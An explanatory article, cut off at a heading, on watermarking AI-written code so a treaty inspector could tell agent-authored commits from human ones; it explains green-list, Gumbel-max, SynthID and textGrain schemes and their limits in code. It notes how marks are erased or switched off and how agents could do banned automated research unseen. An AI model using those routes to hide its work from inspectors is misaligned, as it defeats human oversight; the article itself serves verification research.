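# Watermarking AI-Generated Code to Identify Its Author

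## The question an inspector would ask, and the terms needed to answer it

Code watermarking hides a pattern in software so that someone can later work out where the software came from. The usual method for AI-written code is a statistical watermark, a pattern in the model's choices of words and symbols that readers can't see but that a program can test for if it has a secret value called the key. In 2026 several large AI companies committed to marking their models' text this way, largely because of the European Union's AI Act. One of them was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) puts the number of signatories to the accompanying EU code of practice at around 190. The company's marks also cover Claude Code, its tool for programmers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

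The EU rules exist so that people can recognise AI-generated content. A more demanding use of watermarking would be arms-control-style inspection, where one state checks whether another is keeping a promise about how it develops AI.

### An inspector in the repository

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to restrict automated AI research, meaning research in which AI systems design and test improvements to AI with little human involvement. An inspector at a laboratory has read-only access to its code repository, the archive that holds every version of its software. Changes are saved in sets called commits, each with a date, an author's name and a short message. A commit from last week reworks the routine that trains the laboratory's next model, and it lists a staff engineer as its author. The inspector wants to know whether the engineer wrote it or an agent did. An agent is an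 AI model that runs in a loop, reading files, editing them and launching programs on its own. The inspector has the same question about several thousand other commits.

The scene, with some details added, comes from AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), which proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would be allowed to enter the other country's leading AI companies and read their code, worklogs and internal messages. They could then enforce a ban on autonomous AI research, or a cap on how long agents may work unattended.

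How much authorship matters depends on the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify the research restrictions in such a treaty, including resident auditors, records of code changes that inspectors can request, and AI-assisted code review. The list understandably omits watermarking, because the treaty would restrict research by subject, and a forbidden training algorithm would be a violation whoever wrote it. Under a rule against *automated* research, the same algorithm might be lawful if a person wrote it and a violation if an AI agent did, and an inspector could not tell which by reading the code. This problem is likely to grow, because Scher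 expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026, so the inspector is hypothetical for now. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for international rules in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, though none of its four announced guardrails limits automated research as such. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee on 4 December that the company's chief executive had just proposed legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary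 promises* that promises from a handful of companies will not be enough, and asks who would monitor compliance with anything stronger.

### How a model writes a line of code

A language model writes code as it writes everything else, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. In code it may be a variable name, a bracket or a run of spaces. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at each step it assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the user's request and whatever the model has written so far. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking methods, write the probability of a whole output as a product of these steps. For a request x and an output of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, it comes to:

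P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In most products, software picks each token by a random draw from the model's probabilities. Suppose the model is writing a function that adds up a list of prices and has to name the running sum. It gives `total` a probability of 0.5, `amount` 0.3 and `result` 0.2, where each name is assumed to be one token. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 it writes `total`, from 0.5 to 0.8 it writes `amount`, and above that it writes `result`. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. A different draw could have given the variable a different name, and the function would have worked just as well.

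A statistical watermark is added when the model draws each word at random. Anthropic's version computes the number that decides the draw from the key and the few preceding words, instead of using an arbitrary random number as an ordinary system would. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

### Entropy, or how much choice there was

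The draw can only leave a trace where there was something to choose. Entropy measures how open the choice of next token is, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the tokens that could come next, and p is the probability of each. With two equally likely tokens, each contributes 0.5 × 1, and the entropy is 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the likely one contributes about 0.014 and the unlikely one about 0.066, for a total of about 0.08 bits. The naming choice above has an entropy of about 1.49 bits. When only one token is possible, the entropy is zero, and no watermark can change the token without breaking the code.

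It takes about a dozen 99-to-1 choices to match the entropy of one coin toss. Code has many lopsided choices, because a programming language dictates much of what may come next and a wrong symbol can stop the program from running. Anthropic accepts that code generally carries less of its watermark than other text does, but says the mark can still go in places such as comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores.

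### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

The detector is the program that looks for the pattern. It gives each sample of text or code a score and flags the sample if the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked samples it flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked samples it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means very little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

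Suppose a repository holds 10,000 commits, and agents wrote 100 of them in breach of a ban, all with a watermark. A detector with a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 60 of the forbidden commits and 99 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so well over half of the inspector's accusations would be false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about one false accusation, but it would require a stricter threshold that lets more of the forbidden commits through.

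Neither number covers AI-written code that never had a watermark. Such code counts as unmarked, so the detector is scored as correct when it doesn't flag it. An inspector who takes a 60% detection rate to mean that 60% of the agents' code gets caught is therefore assuming that every agent ran with the watermark switched on. A laboratory that runs its own models could switch it off.

### Other evidence that looks similar

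People often use "watermark" loosely to mean almost any sign that AI was involved in something. Besides a watermark, an inspection could turn up four other kinds of evidence.

The simplest sign of authorship is a label in the commit message. Some coding agents add a line that names the model as a co-author. The label is created by the agent's software or the person saving the change, not by the model's choice of code. It needs no key and works even on a one-character change, which is far too small for a statistical watermark. But a person can also type the label by hand, leave it out, delete it later, or turn off the feature that adds it. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a laboratory's code, which would expose later tampering with the record but not a label that was false from the start.

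Signed file metadata is a note attached to a file, recording which tool made or processed it. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo editors also use. The tool that produces the file creates and signs the note. Anthropic warns that converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can erase the note. The signature makes a forged note hard to pass off, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing a real one. A more basic problem for the inspector is that the metadata covers only some file types. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* lists .svg, .png and .jpg among the formats that Claude signs. Those are image formats, while a laboratory's training code is mostly plain text.

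A style classifier estimates authorship from habits of expression, without a planted signal. Companies such as Pangram sell these classifiers for prose, where one habit Anthropic cites is AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly". In code, the habits might include how a model names variables or how heavily it comments. The model produces this evidence without anyone intending it, and rewriting the passage or training the model into different habits erases it. Since a classifier needs no cooperation from the provider (the organisation that runs the model and serves its output), an inspector could try one on a laboratory that refuses to hand over a key. However, the classifier can mistake a human engineer's code for a model's if their habits are similar.

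Marks in training data trace what a model learned from. In the usual case, described by Dang and colleagues, a provider watermarks its output, a rival trains a model on that output, and the provider then tests the rival model's output for traces of the watermark. The owner of the data creates the mark, and a rival can erase it by paraphrasing the data before training. A positive result would show the inspector that one model had learned from another's output, but not who wrote a particular commit. *Watermarking Large Language Models and the Generated Content* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) makes a related distinction between marking a model, so that its owner can recognise a copy, and marking the text it produces. Only the second kind of mark bears on who wrote a particular piece of code.

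The provider's software embeds a statistical watermark as it generates code, and replacing enough of the tokens erases it. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. The watermark is useful to an inspector mainly because its pattern lies in the tokens themselves, so it remains when an engineer copies code from a chat window into a file and commits it under their own name. A commit label would not survive that, and there would be no signed file to inspect.

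### What the inspector might want to claim

If the detector correctly flags the commit to the training routine, the inspector might want to draw any of three conclusions.

The most modest claim is that the code contains output from a model. A watermark is direct evidence of this if the sample is long enough and has enough entropy.

A stronger claim is that a particular model wrote the code. The watermark can provide evidence for this too, because each detector tests for one key. A match with Anthropic's key suggests the code came from Claude rather than another company's model, which would use a different key. If several models share a key, a match narrows the source only to that group. A match also doesn't show that the model wrote the code from scratch. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and translations carry the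 mark because Claude chooses every word in them. Similarly, if an engineer works out an algorithm in one programming language and has a model convert it to another, the converted code should carry the model's watermark even though the engineer devised the algorithm.

To enforce a ban on automated research, an inspector must show that an agent acted without a human author, and a watermark gives no direct evidence of that. An engineer who asks for a function, reads it and commits it can leave the same pattern as an agent that decided overnight that the function was needed. Figures from Anthropic suggest how much the share of code AI writes can differ from the share of work it leads. More than 80% of the code entering the company's production codebase in 2026 came from Claude, The Decoder reported. Yet the company put the share of its research and development work that AI *led* at 26% in August,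 up from under 1% in February, according to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute described in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). The two figures measure different things over different periods, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Still, a perfect detector run on that codebase would flag most of the code and tell the inspector little about who had been in charge.

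The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic distinguishes between a future in which AI does most of the development while people set the direction and one in which AI systems design their own successors. To tell these apart, an inspector would need to find out who gave the instructions and who approved the result. That evidence, where it exists, is in the prompts, the agents' session logs and the worklogs that AI Frontiers proposes opening to inspectors. It can matter most where a watermark is weakest, as when an agent writes very little code. A treaty might well forbid an agent from changing one number in a configuration file and starting a training run, even though the agent may have written only a single token.

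## How a statistical watermark is embedded and detected

Developers have several ways to tie a model's token choices to the key. These methods differ in how much text the detector needs and how they affect the model's writing.

An example from Raschka (2026) can illustrate several of them. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The weather today is cold and", and it gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.1, where each word is one token.

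The software uses a pseudorandom function to turn the key and the last few tokens into the numbers that steer this choice. The function always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. The detector has the key and the text, so it can recompute the numbers.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed the best-known early method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes a token, the software feeds the key and one or more preceding tokens into a pseudorandom function and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, often half. The split changes with the preceding tokens, so "overcast" may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

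A language model gives every token a raw score before it turns the scores into probabilities. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the raw score of each green token. This multiplies the token's probability by e^δ, after which all the probabilities shrink in proportion so that they still add up to 1:

p′(v) = p(v) e^(δ·g(v)) / Σ p(u) e^(δ·g(u))

Here p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, g(v) is 1 if v is green and 0 if it is red, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4. If "overcast" is green and the other two words are red, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76, while that of "grey" drops from 0.6 to 0.21. If all three words have the same colour, their probabilities don't change. A red word is still likely to be chosen if the model gives it a high enough probability, unless δ is so large that it effectively bans red words.

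The detector goes through the text, works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text every token has a chance γ of being green, so a passage of T tokens should contain about γT of them, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the detector counts G green tokens, the z-score gives the surplus in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. To pass a threshold of z = 4, the count must exceed 100 + 4 × 7.07 = 128.3, so the passage needs at least 129 green tokens. About 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages would reach that count by chance. An inspector who tested the 9,900 innocent commits in the earlier example at this threshold would probably make no false accusations, provided each commit had 200 tokens to score.

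Shorter passages need a higher share of green tokens to pass z = 4. At 50 tokens, 40 of them (80%) must be green, compared with 64.5% at 200 tokens and 56.4% at 1,000. A weak preference for green tokens can therefore be detected in a long document but not in a short one.

The z-score also assumes that each token is independent evidence. If a passage repeats the same phrase 20 times, a token in it that is green by chance counts 20 times. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for Meta's watermark that avoids this by scoring each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once.

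Green lists distort a model's word choices even when the key is random. Suppose δ = 2, γ = 0.5, and the model gives one word a 90% probability and an alternative the other 10%. Half the time, the two words have the same colour and their probabilities don't change. In the other half, the bonus raises the likely word's probability a little if that word is green and lowers it a lot if it is red. Averaged over many keys, the likely word's probability falls to about 83%, so the model writes its second choice more often than it would without the watermark.

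### Aaronson's Gumbel-max method

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already found a way around this problem while working at OpenAI. He recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that he devised his scheme in the autumn of 2022 and gave many talks about it, but never published a paper. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the scheme. OpenAI's leadership decided against using it, mainly because they feared customers would switch to a model without a watermark.

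The method leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. For each token v that could come next, a pseudorandom function turns the key, the preceding tokens and v itself into a number R(v) between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

R(v)^(1/p(v))

Suppose the key gives "grey" the number 0.4, "overcast" 0.8 and "windy" 0.5. Raising each number to the power of one over the word's probability gives 0.4^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.22 for "grey", 0.8^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48 for "overcast" and 0.5^(1/0.1) ≈ 0.001 for "windy". The software writes "overcast" because it has the highest result. An unlikely word can also be chosen, but its number has to be very close to 1.

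It isn't obvious that this rule respects the model's probabilities, but a short calculation shows that it does. Suppose the value for "grey" comes out at some number x. For "grey" to win, the values for the other two words must fall below x. The value for "overcast" is R^(1/0.3), which is below x when R is below x^0.3. Since R is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, that happens with probability x^0.3. For "windy" the probability is x^0.1, and for both together it is x^0.4. The value for "grey" itself has a probability density of 0.6x^(−0.4) at x. Multiplying the two gives 0.6, whatever x is, so "grey" wins 60% of the time, exactly as the model intended. The same cancellation works for any token:

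P(v wins) = ∫₀¹ p(v) x^(p(v)−1) · x^(1−p(v)) dx = p(v)

This is also why the choice looks random to a reader without the key. The calculation assumes truly random numbers, and without the key nobody can tell the output of a good pseudorandom function from those. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), which describes the company's watermark, compares this to faking a series of coin tosses with a secret seed, a starting value that determines every toss. The tosses look real to anyone who doesn't know the seed, but someone who does can replay the series. A fair coin would match a given run of 12 tosses only about once in 4,096 tries.

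To detect the mark, the program computes R for each token that actually appears in the text and adds up the scores

s = −ln(1 − R)

"Overcast", with R = 0.8, scores about 1.61. In unmarked text the scores average 1, because the R values are unrelated to the words. In marked text they average more, since a word with a large R was more likely to be chosen. If the model had two equally likely words to choose from at every step, the marked tokens would average 1.5. Over 200 tokens the total would be about 300, compared with 200 expected by chance, a surplus of roughly seven standard deviations. Under the same conditions a green list with δ = 2 would yield a surplus of about 5.4 standard deviations, so Aaronson's method gives a stronger signal here without biasing the model towards its second choices.

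Neither R nor the score depends on the prompt or on the model's probabilities, so an inspector could test a file without seeing the conversation that led to it. When a commenter on Aaronson's blog asked how a detector could work without the prompt, he replied that this was the main technical problem his scheme solved.

The drawback is that the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same answer. Someone who sends a prompt five times to get five different slogans would get the same one each time.

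### What "distortion-free" means, and what it doesn't

A watermark is distortion-free if each token keeps the model's own probability when averaged over all possible keys. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's textGrain paper, gave an example in Chinese when interviewed for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). A model completing "The weather today is very ..." gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% probability each. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Each key changes the odds, but the average for "warm" over all the keys is still 50%, so the watermark is distortion-free.

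The guarantee therefore covers averages, not single outputs. An answer generated with the watermark will usually differ from the one the model would have generated without it, and may be better or worse. Aaronson responds to this objection by arguing that there was never an original answer to spoil. Before sampling, there was only a distribution of possible answers, and ordinary sampling would also have picked one at random.

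A guarantee for each token separately is also weaker than one for the whole answer. If the same few tokens occur twice in a passage, the key gives the same numbers both times, so the choices of the next token are correlated. A reader with enough samples might notice this. Sander and colleagues point out that such repeats are common in code and in long stretches of model reasoning. One remedy is to use ordinary random numbers whenever a sequence of preceding tokens has already appeared. This restores the guarantee for the whole answer, but the repeated positions no longer carry a mark.

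### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermarks Gemini's text, and Aaronson writes that Anthropic based its own watermark on it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method, which picks each token by running a knockout tournament.

The model first draws several candidates from its own probabilities, and the same word can appear more than once. Suppose it draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". For the first round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each word a 0 or a 1, as if by a coin toss. If "grey" gets 0 and the other two get 1, "overcast" beats the first "grey" and "windy" beats the second. The software then uses the key to assign new values for the final. If "overcast" gets 1 and "windy" gets 0, the software writes "overcast". It settles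 ties at random.

The tournament is distortion-free because every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities and, averaged over the keys, each token is equally likely to get a 1. But when two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner has a 1 with probability 0.75, rather than the 0.5 expected by chance, because at least one of them has a 1 three times out of four. A token matched against itself adds no signal. The detector computes the 0s and 1s for each token in a text and averages them over all the rounds. An average well above 0.5 suggests a watermark.

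Each extra round doubles the number of candidates, so 30 rounds would take more than a billion. Luckily the software can skip the draws and calculate each round's effect on the probabilities directly:

p′(v) = p(v) × (1 + g(v) − S)

Here g(v) is the 0 or 1 for token v, and S is the total probability of the tokens with a 1. In the first round above, S is 0.4, so "overcast" goes from 0.3 to 0.48, "windy" from 0.1 to 0.16 and "grey" from 0.6 to 0.36. The next round starts from these new probabilities. More rounds make the watermark stronger but leave less of the outcome to chance once the key is set.

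Google DeepMind tested the watermark's effect on users by sending some of Gemini's live traffic to a version with the watermark and some to a version without it. Over nearly 20 million responses, the company found no statistically significant difference between the two versions' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI published textGrain on 5 October 2026. It is distortion-free, like the tournament and Aaronson's method, but it puts an explicit limit on how much of the model's freedom the key may use up. The limit is the entropy budget, β, a number between 0 and 1:

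H(token) − H(token | key) ≤ β × H(token)

H(token) is the entropy of the model's choice of next token, as defined earlier, and H(token | key) is the average entropy that remains once the key is known. If β is 0, the key has no influence on the choice, so there is no watermark. As β approaches 1, the key may almost fully determine the choice.

In Li's weather example, an even choice between "warm" and "cold" has an entropy of 1 bit. After a key tilts the odds to 70/30, about 0.88 bits remain, so the tilt removes about 0.12 bits, or 12% of the entropy. A budget of β = 0.12 would allow a tilt of about 70/30 at most.

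Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe the steps mathematically in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks, fill a table with pseudorandom numbers, and select one of the table's columns. The table has a row for each block and a fixed number of columns. The software then looks for the tilts that favour high numbers in the table as strongly as the budget allows. These tilts must cancel out over all the columns, leaving each block with the model's own probability. This is called an optimal transport problem because the same methods are used to plan shipments between warehouses and shops with fixed totals at each end. Finally, the software draws a block using the tilts in the selected column, then draws a word within that block using the model's own probabilities.

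That final draw uses fresh random numbers that don't come from the key, so textGrain keeps some randomness even when the key and the prompt stay the same. For example, a 70/30 tilt towards "warm" still gives "cold" three times in ten. A user who asks the same question again can get a different answer, which can't happen with Aaronson's original method.

The detector finds the table entry for each token's block in the selected column, converts it to a number Y between 0 and 1, and adds up −ln(1 − Y), as in Aaronson's score. The evidence is weaker than in Aaronson's scheme because the key has less influence on which token is chosen. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free method can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy the method removes. If every token offered an even choice and the key used 0.12 bits each time, 200 tokens would supply at most about 24 bits of evidence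 on average. A false-positive rate of one in 30,000 requires roughly 15 bits, which would leave some margin, but that margin would soon disappear in text where the model had less to choose from.

In OpenAI's own tests on ordinary prose, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words), according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection rates were substantially lower in mathematics, where wording is less flexible, and editing lowers them further.

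These figures assume a target false-positive rate of 1%. That is too high for a repository with thousands of commits, so an inspector would have to use a lower one and accept a lower detection rate than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

In comparisons of textGrain with its rivals, each company's own method came out at or near the top of its own test, so small differences probably don't mean much. OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text. Mistral tested 256-token outputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and detected 91–95% of them with its own method, more than with SynthID-Text, textGrain or Meta's TextSeal2. At the same false-positive rate, Meta's researchers tested 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese open-weight model. They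 detected 89% with SynthID-Text, 89% with textGrain and 91% with TextSeal2, a gap well within the margin of error.

The way providers serve their models makes a bigger difference. To save time, a provider can use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a draft token, the software picks a replacement, which in many schemes loses the mark or gets it from a different key. About a third of the text in Meta's experiments consisted of replacements. Detection fell from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text and to 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's method of combining textGrain with speculative decoding brought detection back up to 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Laboratory tests may therefore overstate the detection rate for the same watermark in a fast commercial service.

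Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found a more fundamental weakness when they studied how long a text must be for any detector to succeed as the model's next word becomes more predictable. Let Δ be the probability that the model doesn't write its most likely word. For unedited text, the required length grows in proportion to 1/Δ² for textGrain, but only 1/Δ for Aaronson's method with the best possible detector. If Δ falls from 10% to 1%, textGrain needs about 100 times as much text and Aaronson's method about 10 times as much. They attribute this weakness to the fixed number of columns in textGrain's table rather than to the entropy budget itself. They built a toy watermark with the same budget that remains detectable where textGrain's does not. Adding columns to textGrain's table would also help, though each one requires more computation.

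### Whether a watermark makes the writing worse

Aaronson argues that a watermark need not reduce quality, because a model can nearly always choose from an enormous number of possible answers, most of them about equally good, and the watermark only affects which one it gives. Providers' tests, including Google's live test with Gemini, seem to support this. 樊 reports that OpenAI ran its Astra model on several standard benchmarks with textGrain on and found no loss of practical significance. Mistral found no significant difference in quality, or in benchmarks where the model works as an agent.

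Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*. They gave three small open-weight models short Wikipedia passages and asked 1,000 questions about facts in them, 250 each on numbers, identifiers, dates and times, and qualitative facts. Each model answered every question with and without a watermark. The researchers counted the answers that the watermark changed from right to wrong, then subtracted those it changed from wrong to right. They repeated the test with six watermarking methods, adjusting the strength of each until the detector caught 50%, 90% or 98% of the watermarked answers at a false-positive rate of 1%.

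All six methods lowered accuracy. These are the net losses for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Method | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| SynthID-style tournament | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

SWEET is a version of the green-list method that marks only tokens with enough entropy. DiPmark and GumbelSoft are later methods designed to stay closer to the model's probabilities or to make its answers more varied. Results were similar for the other two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B.

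Ye and colleagues propose two ways a watermark can cause factual errors. It can push the model off the correct token directly, for example from "May 12" to "May 21". It can also change an earlier word. If the watermark makes the model write "session" where it would have written "meeting", the answer still reads well, but the model may then attend less to the part of the passage containing the date. To test this, they turned the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. The model's attention to the relevant evidence still fell as the watermark on the earlier words grew stronger. It fell further when they moved the same question to the end of a list of three, so that more watermarked text came before the answer.

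They also tried two fixes. Leaving factual tokens unmarked cut the loss for green lists at 90% detection from 12.9 points to 2.4, and boosting the model's attention to the evidence brought it down to 0.9. They readjusted the watermark each time to keep detection at that level, so the improvement didn't come simply from weakening the mark.

These findings and the providers' can both be right. The largest losses came from green lists and related methods, whereas Google, OpenAI and Mistral all use distortion-free methods. Ye and colleagues did not test textGrain. They also increased the watermark's strength until it reached a fixed detection rate, even though short factual answers leave little room for a watermark. At 90% detection with green lists, the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts its wording, rose from 1.45 to almost 13. A company that sells a chatbot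 would more likely choose a weaker setting and accept some missed detections. At 50% detection, Llama lost only half a percentage point with the SynthID-style tournament.

The tests also measured different things. Most people who rate a chatbot's answer won't check it against a source, so a fluent sentence with a wrong date may still get a good rating. Benchmarks check answers, but a small loss on exact names and numbers can be hidden by averaging over many kinds of task. A test of only exact facts is much more likely to detect that loss.

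Even so, the losses for Gumbel-max are hard to explain. A watermark that preserved the probabilities of whole answers should turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse, for a net loss of around zero. Ye and colleagues note that a distortion-free method can still make a particular answer wrong, which accounts for individual mistakes but not for a surplus of mistakes over corrections. Repeated phrases might be part of the reason, because they break the guarantee for whole answers. Results from 1,000 similar questions under a single key also may not average out as they would across many keys. Adjusting the watermark's strength could matter too. Plain Gumbel-max has no parameter like δ to increase, and one way to make its watermark easier to detect is to have the model sample more randomly, which would cause extra factual errors even without a watermark. Repeating the experiment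 with many keys and the same sampling settings throughout would help to separate these explanations.

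## Why code has less room for a watermark than prose

Ye and colleagues found that a watermark can make a model get exact names and numbers wrong. This matters more in code, which consists almost entirely of exact names, numbers and symbols. A writer can usually replace "meeting" with "session" in a memo, but calling the same variable `total` on one line and `sum` on the next will probably cause an error.

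Kirchenbauer and colleagues recognized this problem when they proposed green lists. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives the example of a one-line loop that adds up the numbers in an array. The first few symbols determine nearly everything that follows, so a person and a model would type much the same thing. A detector then can't tell them apart, and pushing the model towards a different symbol would spoil the loop.

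### One function, token by token

Suppose an agent has to write a Python function that averages a list of prices. Other code in the project already calls the function `mean_price` and passes it a list, `prices`. The agent writes:

```python
def mean_price(prices):
    # Average over all prices
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
        count += 1
    return total / count
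```

The table sorts its tokens by whether a capable model would probably have had a real choice, which was judged rather than measured. For simplicity, each name, word, number and symbol counts as one token, as does each line break with the indentation after it.

| Line | Open | Fixed or nearly fixed | What fixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `def`, `mean_price`, `(`, `prices`, `)`, `:`, line break | the interface and Python's syntax |
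| 2 | `#`, `Average`, `over`, `all` | `prices`, line break | the sense of the comment |
| 3 | `total` | `=`, `0`, line break | syntax; a sum starts at zero |
| 4 | `count` | `=`, `0`, line break | the same |
| 5 | `price` | `for`, `in`, `prices`, `:`, line break | syntax and the name of the list |
| 6 | none | `total`, `+=`, `price`, line break | names already chosen |
| 7 | none | `count`, `+=`, `1`, line break | names already chosen |
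| 8 | none | `return`, `total`, `/`, `count` | the definition of an average |

Only seven of the 39 tokens (18%) are open. Four of them belong to the comment, which could have been worded differently or left out. The other three are variable names at their first appearance. Once the model has written `total`, it must use the same name on lines 6 and 8, so it chooses the name only once. Lines 3 and 4 could also swap places, but the first word of line 3 determines their order.

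The table hardly shows the biggest choice, which is whether to replace the whole body with `return sum(prices) / len(prices)`. Many Python programmers would write this version, which does the same job in ten tokens and leaves almost no freedom after the first. The model chooses between the two versions with the first token of the body, which is either `return` or something else. This seems typical of code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, cites earlier research in which prediction was hardest at the start of a new line, because the token there determines the structure of what follows.

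Anthropic expects code to carry less of its watermark because there is often only one good continuation, as after "2 + 2 =". It expects comments to carry some of the mark, but an inspector can't easily rely on them, since anyone can delete them without changing what the program does. Without its comment, `mean_price` would have three open tokens out of 33.

Some of the room for a watermark in code is in places where the model isn't sure what is right, and a different token there can change what the code does. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) studied code-completion tools. Human annotators marked the places where a tool should leave a placeholder instead of guessing, and the model's entropy was much higher there than elsewhere. *EARL* (2025) studied code that describes digital circuits. More than 80% of tokens had an entropy below 0.15, and the few with high entropy mostly governed control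 and timing, where a different token can change the circuit.

### A strong bias can break the program

Suppose a model is choosing between two equally good variable names, one green and one red. A green-list bonus of δ = 2 raises the probability of the green name from 50% to 88%. This gives the detector strong evidence, and the program works with either name.

The last line of `mean_price` is different. Suppose the model gives `/` a probability of 99% and `//` the remaining 1%. In Python, `//` rounds the result down, so the function would still run but would return the wrong average for many lists. If `//` is green and `/` is red, the probability of `//` becomes:

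0.01 × 7.39 / (0.01 × 7.39 + 0.99) ≈ 0.07

The model still writes the red token 93% of the time, so the detector gains very little evidence, but the risk of the bug has gone up sevenfold. If the likely token is green instead, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.14%, which doesn't make up for the increase. Over 100 such choices, with the unlikely token green in half of them and red in the other half, the model would write the unlikely token about 3.5 times on average instead of once. The detector would count about 3.4 extra green tokens, or 0.7 standard deviations.

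A smaller bonus would cause fewer bugs, but it would also weaken the signal from the harmless choices. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes this dilemma and gives an example from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. After `return`, the model's first choice was `sum`, which was correct but red. With the watermark on, the model wrote the green token `mean` instead, and the program failed.

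They measured the trade-off with StarCoder, an open-weight model for code, on three sets of Python problems. The table below shows green lists at two settings. The mild setting had the best detection of those that lost roughly a tenth of the correct programs. The strong setting produced the most correct programs of those where marked code outscored human code at least 90% of the time. All detection rates are for a false-positive rate just under 5%, which is far higher than an inspector could accept.

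| Problem set | Correct, no watermark | Correct, mild | Detected, mild | Correct, strong | Detected, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 25.3% | 65.2% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 8.6% | 79.3% |

On DS-1000, which consists of data-science problems, the strong setting ruined two-thirds of the programs that would have worked.

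A distortion-free watermark avoids damaging the code, but code still gives it too little signal to detect reliably. When Lee and colleagues tested one such method, EXP-Edit, on HumanEval, the share of correct programs stayed at about 33%. However, the detector identified only 8.5% of the watermarked programs, little more than the 5% of human programs it was allowed to flag by mistake. Making the model sample more randomly raised detection to 43%, but the share of correct programs fell to 19%. The unmarked model produced equally few correct programs at that setting, so the drop came from the extra randomness rather than the watermark.

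### How fixed tokens dilute the signal

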